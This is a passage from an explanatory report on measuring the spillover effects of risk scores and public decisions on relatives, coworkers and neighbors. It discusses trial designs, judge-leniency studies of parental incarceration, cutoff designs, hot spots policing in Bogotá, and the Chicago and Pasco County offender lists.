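Suppose b is 0.5, a is again 0.4, and half of all defendants are high-risk. If a trial shows scores in half of the cases, a quarter of all cases have a visible high-risk score, so J is 0.4 and the effect is again 12 points. Showing scores in every case lowers J to 0.3 and the effect to 9 points. A researcher who measured 12 points could not tell from that result whether full adoption would produce an effect of 18 points or 9. In a third model, judges lose trust in the tool as they see it make mistakes.

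Imai and colleagues tested for interference and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that this kind of test cannot detect the problem. The test shuffles the order of cases with and without scores but keeps the overall share of cases with scores the same, and in these models that share changes the judge's behavior.

Raji and Liu used data from the Dane County trial to simulate several judges who saw scores in different shares of their cases. The estimated effect on decisions about non-white women changed by up to ten times, while the estimate for white men hardly changed. The simulation shows how much the judges' behavior could distort a trial, but Raji and Liu assumed that behavior rather than observing it.

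Officials may also apply what they learn from the scores to cases where they see no score, for example by paying more attention to every family's history. If this protects children, the trial underestimates the scores' benefit. Grimon and Mills checked for this by comparing three periods of their trial. Such learning should have shrunk the difference between the groups over time, but they found no evidence that it did.

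### Randomizing cases, officials or offices

Randomizing by case gives researchers the most units and usually the most precise estimate, and it works even with a single judge. But officials in these trials also decide cases without a score, so the measured effect may differ from the effect of full adoption.

Researchers can instead give some officials scores in all of their cases and others in none. In the familiarity example, this design would give the correct answer of 18 points. It requires many officials, because they decide cases differently. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examined workers who screen calls to a child abuse hotline. Senior workers were far more likely to send a report for investigation, even when the risk score and other features of the case were similar. Less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely. With only a few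 officials, random assignment could easily put most of the senior ones in one group, so researchers should sort officials by experience before assigning them.

Officials also talk to one another, and in the Colorado trial the workers with scores could not have been kept apart from the rest, because the teams drew on about 170 workers and their membership changed from day to day. In the wider Douglas County trial, the lottery assigned a team for the day, so a family reported twice might have had a score the first time and not the second. That would make its long-term outcomes hard to attribute to either condition.

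Randomizing whole offices, a form of cluster randomization, deals with conversations between colleagues and competition for the same investigators, but it leaves few units to compare. A compromise, based on the French job-counseling experiment, would show some officials scores in all of their cases, some in half and some in none. Researchers could then measure whether officials follow the score more often when they always have it. Raji and Liu call for more work on such designs, which researchers have rarely used to study how people make decisions with algorithms.

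### Whose outcomes the studies recorded

None of these designs can measure effects on people whose outcomes nobody records. The table lists each study's main outcomes and some of the people for whom it recorded none.

| Study | Main outcomes | Affected people without one |
|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Hospital visits by children named in the report, including siblings | Parents, children not named in the report |
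| Baron and colleagues | Foster placements, services and later reports for the children | Parents, other relatives |
| Eiermann | Confirmed maltreatment of investigated children | Parents, siblings outside the investigation |
| Rittenhouse | Investigations and removals of Black and white children | Parents, other relatives |
| Eiermann and colleagues | Caseworkers' discussions and decisions | Children, parents |
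| Dane County trial | The judge's decision, new crimes by the defendant | The defendant's children and partner |

The Colorado trial provides the best evidence that a tool helped families. Hospitals recorded the injuries, so the result does not depend on the agency's judgment of its own work. The average report named more than two children, and the researchers followed siblings as well as the child at the center of the allegation. The improvement did not require more investigations. Hospital visits for cancer and COVID did not fall, and the total number of visits barely changed, which suggests that children did not merely look safer because parents avoided hospitals for fear of another report. Parents probably benefited too if their children had fewer injuries, but nobody measured this.

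Hospital records are a poor way to detect harm that an investigation itself can cause. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, but in the mathematical model in the earlier version of their paper, they assume that overestimating a child's risk only wastes the agency's resources and does the child no harm. Their cost-benefit calculation values the protection of about 20 children at $5 million over their lifetimes, compared with about $280,000 for building and running the tool. The calculation does not include harm to a parent who loses a job or stops trusting the school that made the report.

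This omission may not matter much in Colorado. The number of investigations stayed the same, so for every family that was visited because of the score, another was spared a visit. That reasoning does not apply to Northampton County, where foster placements rose, or to the high-risk families in Eiermann's study.

Fear could also spread to families nobody has reported. Douglas County's model uses public benefits records, and parents who hear about this might stop claiming benefits, as some citizens did under Secure Communities. A trial within one county cannot detect this, because families with and without scores have heard the same rumors.

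The harm to parents would be easier to measure. The Colorado county's records identify every adult named in a report and show how each is related to the children. Grimon and Mills found the children's hospital visits by matching names, birth dates and genders, and with permission researchers could find the parents' visits the same way.

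## Natural experiments on the families of people jailed or refused benefits

Researchers who cannot run a trial can sometimes use the chance already involved in a decision. Many courts assign criminal cases to judges at random, and some judges jail far more people than others. Researchers can therefore compare the children of defendants who happened to get a strict judge with the children of those who got a lenient one. A study that uses chance or a rule in this way is a *natural experiment*. In most of these studies, people made the decisions without risk scores. But several countries keep records that link defendants to their children, so researchers have followed some of these children for up to 20 years.

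### From a judge's strictness to the effect of prison

Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues (2018), in *Intergenerational Effects of Incarceration*, used this design in Norway. It has four steps.

1. For each case, calculate how often the judge jailed defendants in all of his or her other cases. Leaving out the current case keeps the defendant's own circumstances out of the measure.
2. Compare judges only with colleagues in the same court and year, because the lottery takes place among them.
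3. Check that a judge's strictness does not predict anything about defendants before the trial, such as their age, job or criminal record.
4. Divide the difference in the children's outcomes by the difference in the share of parents jailed.

The Norwegian data covered 597 judges with an average of 238 cases each. A judge near the strict end jailed about 54 percent of defendants, while one near the lenient end jailed 37 percent, according to a later review by the same team, *Measuring the Intergenerational Effects of Incarceration* (Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues, 2021).

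Suppose that strict judges jail 50 percent of defendants and lenient judges jail 40 percent. Years later, 10.4 percent of the children in the first group have a criminal conviction, compared with 10.0 percent in the second. The implied effect of jailing a parent is

(10.4 − 10.0) / (50 − 40) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

If each judge's group contains 1,000 defendants with one child each, the strict judges jail 100 more parents and 4 more children end up with a conviction. The choice of judge made no difference to the other 900 families, so the whole difference of 4 children must come from those 100 families.

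The calculation assumes that the judge affects the child only through the decision to jail the parent. Suppose strict judges also give larger fines to the defendants they do not jail, and those fines lead to convictions for 2 of the 1,000 children. Prison then accounts for only 2 of the 4 additional convictions, so its true effect is 2 percentage points instead of 4. The fines changed the conviction rate by only 0.2 points, but the method divides by a tenth, which turns that into an error of 2 points. The division also magnifies random errors, which is why these studies need so many cases.

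Researchers cannot test this assumption fully, but it is more plausible in some courts. In Sweden, judges can usually impose only one type of punishment, guidelines largely determine the length of a sentence, and there is no plea bargaining. *The Intergenerational Effects of Parental Incarceration* (Grönqvist, Niknami and colleagues, 2024) also found that strict judges there were no more likely to convict than lenient ones. In Colombia, judges differ in both how often they convict and how often they jail. *Parental Incarceration and Children's Educational Attainment* (Arteaga, 2021) therefore compared parents whose judges were equally likely to convict but differed in how often they jailed.

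The design also assumes that a strict judge would jail everyone a lenient judge would. This assumption fails if one judge is stricter on drug crime and the other is stricter on violence. Grönqvist and colleagues measured strictness separately for different kinds of defendants, such as men and women, and got similar results.

Under these assumptions, the estimate applies only to parents whose punishment depends on which judge they get, about 15 percent of the Swedish defendants. Another 18 percent would have gone to prison under any judge and 67 percent under none, and the effect on their children could be quite different. But the first group may be the right one to study when evaluating a pretrial risk score, since a score is most likely to change decisions that judges disagree about.

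Interference between families can still bias the comparison. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Parental Incarceration Revisited*, a recent study found that when someone in a child's household goes to prison, school results fall slightly for the child and the child's peers. Some of those peers may be children whose parents got a lenient judge, in which case the judge design would understate the harm and miss any harm that reached all the children in a town.

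### Harm in Sweden, benefits in Ohio and Colombia

The Swedish study covers parents tried between 1996 and 2004, most of whose children were around 11 to 14 at the time. Having a strict judge rather than a lenient one raised the parent's chance of going to prison by about 5.4 percentage points and the child's chance of being convicted between the ages of 15 and 17 by 0.48 points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of jailing a parent, an increase of 8.8 points in the child's chance of a conviction. Jailing a parent also reduced the child's chance of finishing high school by 14.1 points and of having a job at 25 by 24.6 points. In an ordinary comparison that adjusted for family background, the effect on convictions was only 1.5 points.

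These estimates have changed a good deal between versions. A 2017 draft by Dobbie, Grönqvist and colleagues reported no detectable effect on education. Among the most disadvantaged children, the 2018 version found an 18-point rise in teenage crime and more teenage pregnancies. The 2019 version found a 10-point rise in convictions for the same group. The current estimate for these children is 12.1 points, and the effect on teenage parenthood has disappeared. Every version finds a rise in crime, but its exact size is less certain than a single published figure might suggest.

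*The Effects of Parental and Sibling Incarceration* (Norris, Pecenco and Weaver, 2021), by contrast, found that jailing a parent in Ohio reduced the child's own chance of going to jail or prison by 4.9 percentage points, and that the children lived in somewhat better neighborhoods as adults. Arteaga's Colombian study, which linked the records of about 90,000 convicted parents to their children's schooling, also found a benefit.

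| Place | Typical prison sentence | Estimated effect of jailing a parent on the child |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 3 months | Teenage convictions up 8.8 points |
| Norway | 8 months | Criminal charges down 3.5 points (95% interval: down 22 to up 15) |
| Ohio | About 3 years (US average) | Child's own incarceration down 4.9 points |
| Colombia | 4.4 years | Schooling up 0.78 years, or 10% |

Bhuller and colleagues report no evidence of an effect on children's crime or school performance in Norway. The interval around their estimate is wide enough to include both the harm found in Sweden and a benefit like the one found in Ohio, so the result does not show that children were unharmed.

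In the *Online Appendix for The Effects of Parental and Sibling Incarceration*, Norris and colleagues compare Ohio and Sweden on how a parent's incarceration affects whether a child faces criminal charges as a juvenile. They estimate a fall of 6.4 percentage points in Ohio, while the 2019 Swedish paper estimates a rise of 5.4. The gap of almost 12 points is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

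### Why the direction changes

Imprisoning a parent can take away a child's carer or remove a violent person from the home. Suppose it raises the chance of a bad outcome by 10 percentage points for some children and lowers it by 10 points for the rest. The average effect is a harm of 4 points if 70 percent of the children are in the first group, and a benefit of 4 points if 30 percent are. The average effect could therefore be harmful in one country and beneficial in another, even if prison affected each kind of family the same way in both.

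The borderline defendants seem to differ between studies. Norris and colleagues report that about 15 percent of their borderline defendants faced charges for a violent offense, compared with 5 percent in Sweden, and 34 percent faced drug charges, compared with 11 percent. In Colombia, people serve time only if their sentence is above a threshold, currently four years, so even a borderline defendant has probably done something serious. Arteaga also found that children seemed to benefit most when even a lenient judge would jail the parent.

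The length of the sentence could matter too. Three months is long enough for a parent to lose a job and for a household to fall into disorder, but perhaps too short for the family to adjust to life without that parent. Norris and colleagues suggest that longer and harsher sentences may also deter children from crime. They call all these explanations speculative. With so few countries to compare, nobody can separate the effect of sentence length from the effects of welfare systems or crime rates.

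The studies also measure different things. The Ohio data do not include the children's jobs or earnings, and Norris and colleagues use neighborhoods as a rough guide to the children's finances. In Sweden, jailing a parent had no significant effect on how poor the child's adult neighborhood was, but it greatly reduced the child's employment. The better neighborhoods in Ohio are therefore weak evidence that the children were financially better off. The difference in measures does not explain the opposite effects on crime.

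The Swedish researchers, Grönqvist and colleagues, think that strain on the remaining parent, and possibly the trauma of separation, explains the harm to children better than lost income does. The jailed parents' earnings fell mainly in the better-off families, while the harm to children was concentrated in the poorest. The effects were larger when the other parent was already struggling, for example with a low income or a drug problem. They were also larger for children who had been living with the jailed parent. Those children's chance of a teenage conviction rose by 26 percentage points. Many of these subgroup estimates are imprecise.

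Arteaga's sample consists of parents who lived with their children, and she suggests this as one reason for the large benefit in Colombia. Living together may strengthen the effect of losing a parent, whether that effect is good or bad. An address file could therefore help an agency find the children most affected, but it wouldn't show whether they are better or worse off.

The direction of the spillover can vary within one country. In *Incarceration Spillovers in Criminal and Family Networks*, Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues found that when a Norwegian defendant went to prison, the chance that a younger brother would face criminal charges within four years fell by 32 percentage points. For members of the defendant's criminal network, it fell by 51 points. The total drop in crimes among brothers and network members was larger than the drop in the defendant's own crimes. These figures don't measure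 any distress the brothers felt, but the spillover is hard to describe simply as harm.

Anyone who builds an assumed harm to children into a decision rule could therefore adjust the rule in the wrong direction. In the invented bail example at the start, a judge was willing to release single parents at a higher risk than childless defendants, because jailing them would hurt their children. If jailing borderline parents helped their children on average, a judge using the same arithmetic would jail parents more readily than other people, which few people would consider fair. Arteaga concludes that children whose convicted parents narrowly avoid prison are vulnerable and that the government could do more to protect them. She does not recommend more imprisonment, and the government can protect these children without jailing anyone.

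### Disability benefits on appeal

The judge design also works for benefits when chance determines who hears an appeal. In *Family Welfare Cultures* (2014), Dahl, Kostøl and Mogstad studied Norwegians who appealed after the state refused them disability benefits. When a judge granted a parent's appeal, the parent's adult children became more likely to receive disability benefits in later years.

Whether a refusal harms the next generation by this route depends on which children don't apply. A son who could work may be better off never applying, but a daughter who is seriously ill may go without money she is entitled to. Either way there is one fewer claim, so an evaluation would also need to record the children's health and income.

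In *Disability Benefits, Consumption Insurance, and Household Labor Supply*, Autor, Kostøl and colleagues (2019) found that when married applicants were refused disability benefits, their spouses' work made up for much of the income the benefits would have provided. Single applicants did not have this protection.

Household income can therefore be a misleading measure of harm. Suppose a refusal costs a husband $1,000 a month and his wife takes extra shifts that bring in $800. The household's income falls by only $200, but she has given up her evenings and he may have lost his carer for part of the day. An evaluator who recorded only income would miss most of what happened to the wife, so it would be better to record her hours of work as well. The Swedish prison results suggest that partners are least able to help in the families that need it most, because those partners are already struggling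 themselves.

### Comparing relatives on either side of a cutoff

Many decisions depend on a score instead of a judge. Suppose an agency acts on everyone who scores 70 or more. People who score 69 and 71 are probably very similar, but the agency acts only on those who score 71. A *regression discontinuity design* compares people just below such a cutoff with people just above it. To measure a spillover, researchers compare the relatives of these two groups.

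Couples complicate this design because both partners may be near the cutoff. A wife whose husband has just crossed it may have crossed it herself, and the effect of his treatment is easy to confuse with the effect of hers. Researchers usually avoid the problem by studying only people who are far from the cutoff themselves. This excludes couples in which both partners are near the cutoff, so researchers cannot learn whether a second treatment in the same household does more damage than the first.

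Kämpfen, O'Donnell and Qin (2026), in *Family Health Spillovers*, instead analyzed both partners' numbers at once. They used a Chinese survey whose staff measured people's blood pressure and warned anyone with an average of at least 140 over 90 (either number was enough). Each couple falls into one of four groups: neither warned, husband only, wife only, or both. In simplified form, the wife's blood pressure about two and a half years later is

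Y = a + b·H + c·W + d·H·W + gradual trends

H is 1 if the survey staff warned the husband, and W is 1 if they warned the wife. The trends allow the wife's later blood pressure to vary smoothly with both partners' original readings, at a different rate in each group, which leaves only the sudden jump at the cutoff. For a couple right at both cutoffs, the husband's warning changes the wife's blood pressure by b if she was not warned and by b + d if she was. The researchers average these jumps over couples near the husband's cutoff.

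Warning a husband lowered his wife's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) by an estimated 9.4 points, or 7.5 percent. Her chance of having high blood pressure fell by 24 percentage points. Wives who had received no warning themselves also ate better and lost weight. Yet the warning had no detectable effect on the husband's own blood pressure, so an evaluation of only the people who received warnings would have found no effect.

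Warning a wife had no detectable effect on her husband. Kämpfen and colleagues suggest that households respond more to a threat to a man's health, for instance by cooking healthier meals, and that women benefit more from those changes. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks, because the 95 percent interval for husbands runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 9, which includes a benefit nearly as large as the one for wives.

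The main estimates use only 384 of the 3,595 couples, because few had both partners near a cutoff. They also exclude people whose average was exactly 140 or 90, because suspiciously many readings were round numbers. With these people included, the effect on wives' systolic pressure is smaller and no longer statistically significant. A warning also offers useful advice, unlike an accusation of fraud, so the study's method is more relevant here than the size of its effects.

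### An automatic income check and the coworkers who heard about it

Uruguay's AFAM-PE program pays low-income families with children and has used an income cutoff to stop payments automatically. Each month the administration compares each family's registered income per person with a threshold, using simple data matching without machine learning. A family over the threshold can lose its payments without warning, and the official notice does not clearly explain why. In a survey, only 9 percent of recipients knew of any requirement beyond school attendance and health checks.

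*Enforcement Spillovers and the Efficiency Costs of Means-Tested Transfers* (Vilá, Bergolo and Cruces, 2026) measured spillovers onto coworkers who received the same benefit, rather than onto relatives. Coworkers of people just above the threshold had registered earnings 20 percent lower than coworkers of people just below it. Because crossing the threshold did not always lead to a suspension, the study divided this gap by the difference in suspension rates, as the judge design divides by the difference in imprisonment rates. Each suspension reduced a coworker's registered earnings by about a third, and the effect lasted at least a year.

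Most of these coworkers apparently kept working, but in informal jobs that the monthly check cannot detect. The effect was nearly three times as large when the suspended person had contacted the program to ask what had happened, and coworkers who did not receive the benefit showed no significant response. News of the rule therefore seems to explain the effect much better than trouble at the firm does.

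It is hard to say how much this harmed the coworkers. The drop in their registered earnings overstates their loss, because they still had informal pay that no record shows. But in Uruguay, access to health insurance, unemployment insurance and a pension mostly depends on registered work, so they also lost protection that income figures don't include. They became 9 percentage points less likely to have their own benefit suspended, which was presumably their reason for leaving registered work.

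The public lost money as well. Vilá and colleagues estimate how much recipients value each dollar the program costs the government, after changes in tax revenue and other spending. Their estimate is 53 cents when they count only the suspended families' reactions, and 36 cents when they include coworkers' reactions. A study that followed only households would have missed the difference, because the harm spread through the workplace.

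Vilá and colleagues cite research by Jinkins and coauthors in which cutting people's welfare benefits affected crime among their neighbors. Counting this spillover raised the estimated value of welfare programs by 20 percent.

### Using the cutoff in a risk score

Researchers could study a risk score in the same way if an agency always acts at the same cutoff. Suppose the invented program that flags adults for overpaid benefits now flags every adult who scores 70 or more and, as in the earlier version, two flags leave a household with no income. The table shows how many months of hardship researchers would find among couples in which both partners score close to 70.

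| | Partner just below 70 | Partner just above 70 | Effect of partner's flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult just below 70 | 0 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Adult just above 70 | 2 months | 5 months | 3 months |

A study that left out couples with two borderline scores could easily miss that the second flag does three times as much harm to the partner as the first. If the agency knew this, it could require a caseworker to approve any second flag at the same address.

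When officials act on only some flags, researchers can estimate the harm from each stopped payment by dividing the harm from a flag by the share of flags that lead to a stop. If half of flags lead to a stopped payment, and partners of people just above the cutoff have half a month more hardship than partners of people just below it, each stopped payment causes one month of hardship. This is correct only if a flag does no harm unless the payment stops, but an investigation may well upset a family even when the payment continues.

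Such a study would need the scores, stored before anyone acted on them. Eiermann could not obtain the scores for the child protection tools described earlier, although the tools' 50 percent cutoff would have suited a study of parents and siblings.

Researchers should also check whether unusually many cases fall just above or just below the cutoff. Officials who know the cutoff may change an entry to push a family over it or keep them under it, and families on the two sides would then differ even before the decision. The comparison is also unreliable if a second program uses the same cutoff, because the relatives' outcomes would reflect both programs.

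Even a sound cutoff study covers only borderline cases. The families with the highest scores may be those that can least afford to lose a payment, or those in which a child most needs someone to step in, and comparing families who score 69 with families who score 71 cannot show which. If the agency assigns flagged cases to caseworkers at random, researchers could also use the judge design, since some caseworkers will stop payments more readily than others. That would cover families with much higher scores, if caseworkers disagree about them.

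## Policing by place and by list

Police departments use predictions in two main ways. Some send officers to streets where past records or a model suggest crime is likely. Others give officers the names of people who seem likely to shoot someone, be shot or commit another crime. A patrol affects everyone who lives on the street and possibly people on the next one, while a visit to a named person affects whoever else is at home. Researchers have run very large experiments on patrols but have mostly counted crimes. The main evidence on lists is an evaluation of one in Chicago, along with newspaper reports and court records about another in Florida.

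### How researchers look for crime that has moved

Hot spots policing concentrates patrols on the streets with the most crime. More than 90 percent of US police agencies use some form of it, according to *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019).

The effects of the patrols can spill over to nearby streets, raising or lowering crime there. Thieves may move around the corner, which criminologists call *displacement*. They may also avoid the whole neighborhood, which makes nearby streets safer too and is known as *diffusion*. Because of displacement, a program that reduces crime where officers patrol can still increase it across the city.

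To measure spillovers, researchers usually draw a *buffer zone* around each hot spot, often one or two blocks wide. They compare crime in the zones around hot spots that got extra patrols with crime in the zones around those that didn't. A narrow zone misses crime that moves farther, as in the earlier example of the officer who pushed crime several blocks away. Some studies also measure the zones only after the patrols have ended, when the thieves may have returned to the hot spots.

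In a dense city the buffer zones overlap, which can hide displacement even if the zones are wide enough to capture it. Suppose the patrols push four crimes from a hot spot into its buffer zone, and two of them happen on streets that are also in the buffer zone of an unpatrolled hot spot. The first zone then has four extra crimes and the second has two, so comparing the two zones shows only two displaced crimes.

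The estimate of the direct effect can also be wrong. When crime moves to the unpatrolled hot spots used for comparison, the patrols look more effective than they are.

### Two thousand streets in Bogotá

In 2016 Bogotá ran a trial large enough to deal with most of these problems. The city has 136,984 street segments, each the length of street between two intersections. Blattman and colleagues worked with the police to choose 1,919 segments with moderate to high crime, without using a predictive algorithm. A lottery then gave 756 of them extra patrols for eight months, which raised police time there from 92 to 169 minutes a day. It also gave 201 segments better city services, such as lighting and clean-up, and 75 got both.

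The city hired no extra officers for this. Patrols doubled their time on two of the roughly 130 segments in their area. Location records taken every 30 seconds showed that the other segments lost little patrol time, so any rise in crime nearby was probably not caused by police leaving.

The researchers sorted untreated segments into those within 250 meters of the nearest treated segment, those 250 to 500 meters away, and those farther away. This is an exposure mapping based on distance. They first compared the groups to see how far crime had spread, then used segments beyond that distance as the baseline for measuring the direct effect.

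However, a lottery among hot spots does not make these groups alike. Streets near many hot spots are more likely to be close to a patrolled one, just as people with many relatives in a study are more likely to have a flagged relative. These streets are probably in busier areas with more crime, so a plain comparison would count this difference as displacement. Neighboring streets also tend to end up in the same group, in clusters with no clear edges, so the usual formulas for margins of error do not work. Blattman and colleagues call this "fuzzy clustering".

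They dealt with the second problem by rerunning the lottery on a computer. Each rerun assigns the patrols to a different set of hot spots and recalculates the estimate from the same crime records, assuming the patrols had no effect on anyone. If the real estimate is larger than nearly all of the simulated ones, chance is unlikely to explain it. The method needs no formula for how crime on one street relates to crime on the next, because every rerun uses the real map.

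The patrols and services together prevented an estimated 100 crimes on the treated segments. With nearby streets included, the estimated effect was an increase of about 800 crimes across the city, or 2 percent. The 90 percent confidence interval for this total includes zero, so this is weak evidence that crime increased. It is better evidence against a large benefit, since the interval excludes a fall of more than 2 or 3 percent. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), the journal version, sets that limit at 2 percent.

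Property crimes rose by an estimated 990, while violent crimes fell by an estimated 177, including about 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. Neither change is statistically significant, but the difference between them is. Blattman and colleagues suggest that people who steal for money will move to places without police, whereas a fight that officers prevent may not happen later or somewhere else. This interpretation seems plausible, but they made it after seeing the results.

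On these estimates, such a program would be worthwhile if preventing one violent crime matters more than preventing about 5.6 property crimes (990/177), a weighting many people would accept. The people whose homes are burgled as a result are still bystanders who live on streets the program did not select.

The trial's size matters because the displaced crime was spread thinly. About 900 crimes (the rise of 800 plus the 100 prevented) moved to roughly 78,000 segments within 250 meters of the experimental ones, or one extra crime for every 87 segments. The median hot spots study has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. If each of 30 patrolled hot spots had 40 segments around it, displacement at Bogotá's rate would add about 14 crimes to the some 350 those segments would otherwise have, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

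### What other trials found, with and without an algorithm

Reviews of hot spots policing are more favorable. The largest recent one, by Anthony Braga and colleagues (2019), covers 65 studies. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of 78 tests, and where researchers checked for effects on nearby areas, the benefits spread there more often than crime moved there. Braga and Weisburd (2020) see little disagreement today that the method reduces crime, but they note that the review's average effect is "small" on a standard scale and ask what policy it can justify.

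The review and the Bogotá trial can both be right, because many of the studies measured displacement only within a block or two, and some did not measure it at all. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), which examines police crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil, makes the same criticism of research that covers part of a city and only the immediate surroundings of each intervention. Of the nine larger studies that Blattman and colleagues consider most reliable, six found diffusion and three found displacement. This is reasonable evidence that crime doesn't simply move to nearby streets, but it doesn't rule out small increases spread over thousands of streets.

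A second large Colombian trial, in Medellín, supports some caution. *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) describes a lottery that selected 384 of 967 hot spots for six months of heavier patrols in 2015, with patrol time rising from about an hour a day to at least 105 minutes. Blattman and colleagues found small direct effects and no sign of diffusion, although the margins of error were too wide to rule out displacement. Statisticians still use the data to develop better tests. *Finite-Sample Valid Randomization Tests for Monotone Spillover Effects* (2025) groups streets by how many patrolled streets are nearby (zero, one, two, or at least three) to test whether crime rises with that number, without assuming how much each additional street matters.

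None of these results shows what a predictive algorithm adds. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, by Mohler, Short and colleagues, tested this in three police divisions in Los Angeles and two in Kent, England. Their model assumes that each crime temporarily raises the risk of more crime nearby, somewhat as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. The trials compared patrols in areas chosen by the model with patrols in areas crime analysts chose by hand. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluations, reports the Los Angeles result as a 7.4 percent reduction in crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol, relative to the analysts' choices.

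This finding concerns an algorithm, and the comparison was randomized. But the outcome combined burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, the kinds of crime that seemed to move in Bogotá. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from the think tank R Street, points out that several of the researchers also had a financial stake in PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software. R Street contrasts the result with a randomized trial of a different model by the research organization RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, which found no meaningful drop in property crime. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) gives possible reasons for that result, including a small sample and officers who did not follow the program.

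Before-and-after figures are even less reliable. When Atlanta tried PredPol in two zones in 2013, crime fell by 8 and 9 percent in those zones and rose in the zones without it. The department then adopted the software across the city. The figures would look the same if some of the crime had moved from the two trial zones to the others.

The Los Angeles and Shreveport results above cover only crimes. In Bogotá, the researchers also surveyed about 24,000 people on crimes they had not reported, how safe they felt and their attitudes to the state. Patrols there continued to stop and frisk people they found suspicious, and twice as much patrolling may have meant more stops. The main results do not include any effect of the stops on the people stopped or their families.

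### Chicago's list of people at risk

Chicago police piloted the first version of the Strategic Subject List in 2013. It predicted a person's chance of being killed from their links to homicide victims. A link meant that the person had been arrested with someone who later became a victim, or with someone who had once been arrested with a victim. The model counted these links over the previous five years and gave more weight to recent ones. A man's score could therefore rise because someone he was once arrested with had been killed.

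The department had planned to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each of its 22 districts, plus everyone above a cutoff. That plan would have allowed the cutoff comparison described in the last section, but officials changed the list by hand and left off many people with high scores. The department also would not assign people to the list at random. Saunders and colleagues, who evaluated the pilot for RAND, instead compared the 426 people on the list with unlisted people who had similar scores, ages and arrest histories.

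Being on the list did not measurably change a person's chance of being shot or killed over the following year. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims in that period were on it. Homicides in Chicago fell by about four a month when the list came out, but the researchers found a similar drop when they tested a release date several months earlier, so the decline had started before the list.

Listed people were 39 percent more likely to have some recorded contact with the police, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on nine arrests in the listed group and five in the matched group. The police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked for suspects in this list of likely victims. The extra arrests could mean that officers solved more shootings, or that they were quicker to arrest people whose names they already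 had. The study did not follow the cases to conviction, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Some relatives dealt with the police because of the list. Commanders had almost no guidance on how to use the names, and most told their officers to contact the people listed. In seven districts, officers did so on a schedule, usually by going to people's homes or other places they might be. In one district, the commander or a deputy visited listed people or their families with someone from a nonprofit to warn them of the danger. A mother told that her son was at risk might have been grateful, frightened, or both. Saunders and colleagues recorded no outcomes for relatives, so the effect on them is unknown.

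Their results also apply only to a small pilot. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that nobody had evaluated versions two to five. By version five, the model had stopped using links to other people's arrests and relied on a person's own record, including arrests that never led to a conviction. But it scored 398,684 people, because it covered anyone arrested in the previous four years. Any sworn officer could look up the scores, and the department shared some of them with prosecutors and the county sheriff.

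The scores also went two and a half years without an update. One district commander believed that about 95 percent of the people with a score were gang members or associates, while 16 percent were confirmed members in the department's own data. Dropping the arrest links stopped an acquaintance's death from raising a person's score, but it did not help people who lived with someone on the list. The program ended in November 2019.

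### Pasco County and the families of listed people

In Pasco County, Florida, policing based on a list heavily affected the relatives of the people on it. The sheriff's office gave people points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), found that a score could also go up when someone appeared in five or more police reports, including as a witness or victim. A computer produced a pool of names every three months, and analysts chose about 100 "prolific offenders" from it by hand. The system, which lawyers for the families later called "a glorified Excel spreadsheet", was simple and relied a good deal on human judgment.

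Deputies then repeatedly visited the people on the list. The newspaper counted more than 12,500 checks in five years and almost 1,000 people targeted, at least a tenth of them under 18. Deputies visited one 15-year-old, whose only charges were for stealing motorized bicycles, at least 21 times in about four months, although he already had a probation officer. They threatened to cite his 19-year-old sister unless she let them search the house, and later ticketed his mother for a missing house number and a broken-down car.

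The harm often spread through such tickets. A former corporal told the newspaper that when families would not cooperate, his team looked for violations such as long grass, and that people who didn't pay the fines could end up with an arrest warrant. One mother got a $2,500 fine for keeping five chickens. Deputies arrested a father after seeing his son's 17-year-old friend smoking a cigarette in the house. Prosecutors dropped those charges, but deputies arrested him twice more within months. He moved his family to a motel and then to another county.

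Of the 21 families the reporters interviewed, nine had received or been threatened with such citations, and four had seriously considered moving. Two parents welcomed the visits because they were having trouble with their children, and a third parent did not mind them. Families who agree to talk to a newspaper may have had worse experiences than other listed families, so these proportions probably do not hold for the whole list.

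The sheriff's office defended the program by pointing to a fall in burglaries and thefts. McGrory and Bedi found that property crime had fallen by a similar amount in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, while violent crime had risen only in Pasco. This comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think the program reduced crime.

Three of the four people who sued were parents of people on the list. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2024) describes internal meetings at which the sheriff's office discussed the parents as associates of their own children and emphasized their code violations. It also mentions evidence that a deputy might have reported two of the parents to child protection services out of spite. However, deputies had often come to the homes because someone had called about a crime, and in one case a mother had called about her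 own son.

The judge held in August 2024 that the written policy was not unconstitutional on its face. The judge left for trial the question of whether deputies had interfered with the parents' family lives, because the two sides disagreed about the facts. But the judge rejected the argument that the parents had a separate right not to be punished for their children's conduct, finding that the parents bore some responsibility for the citations and that the sheriff's actions did not meet the very high standard of shocking the conscience.

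The fourth plaintiff, a young woman who was on the list herself, had been staying with a family friend. After deputies visited, the friend threatened to throw her out if the deputies came back, and she eventually left. The judge dismissed this part of her case because she had not shown that the friendship was close enough to a family relationship to have the same protection. A spillover can return to the person it started from, who in this case lost a place to live. An evaluation that recorded only arrests would have missed that loss.

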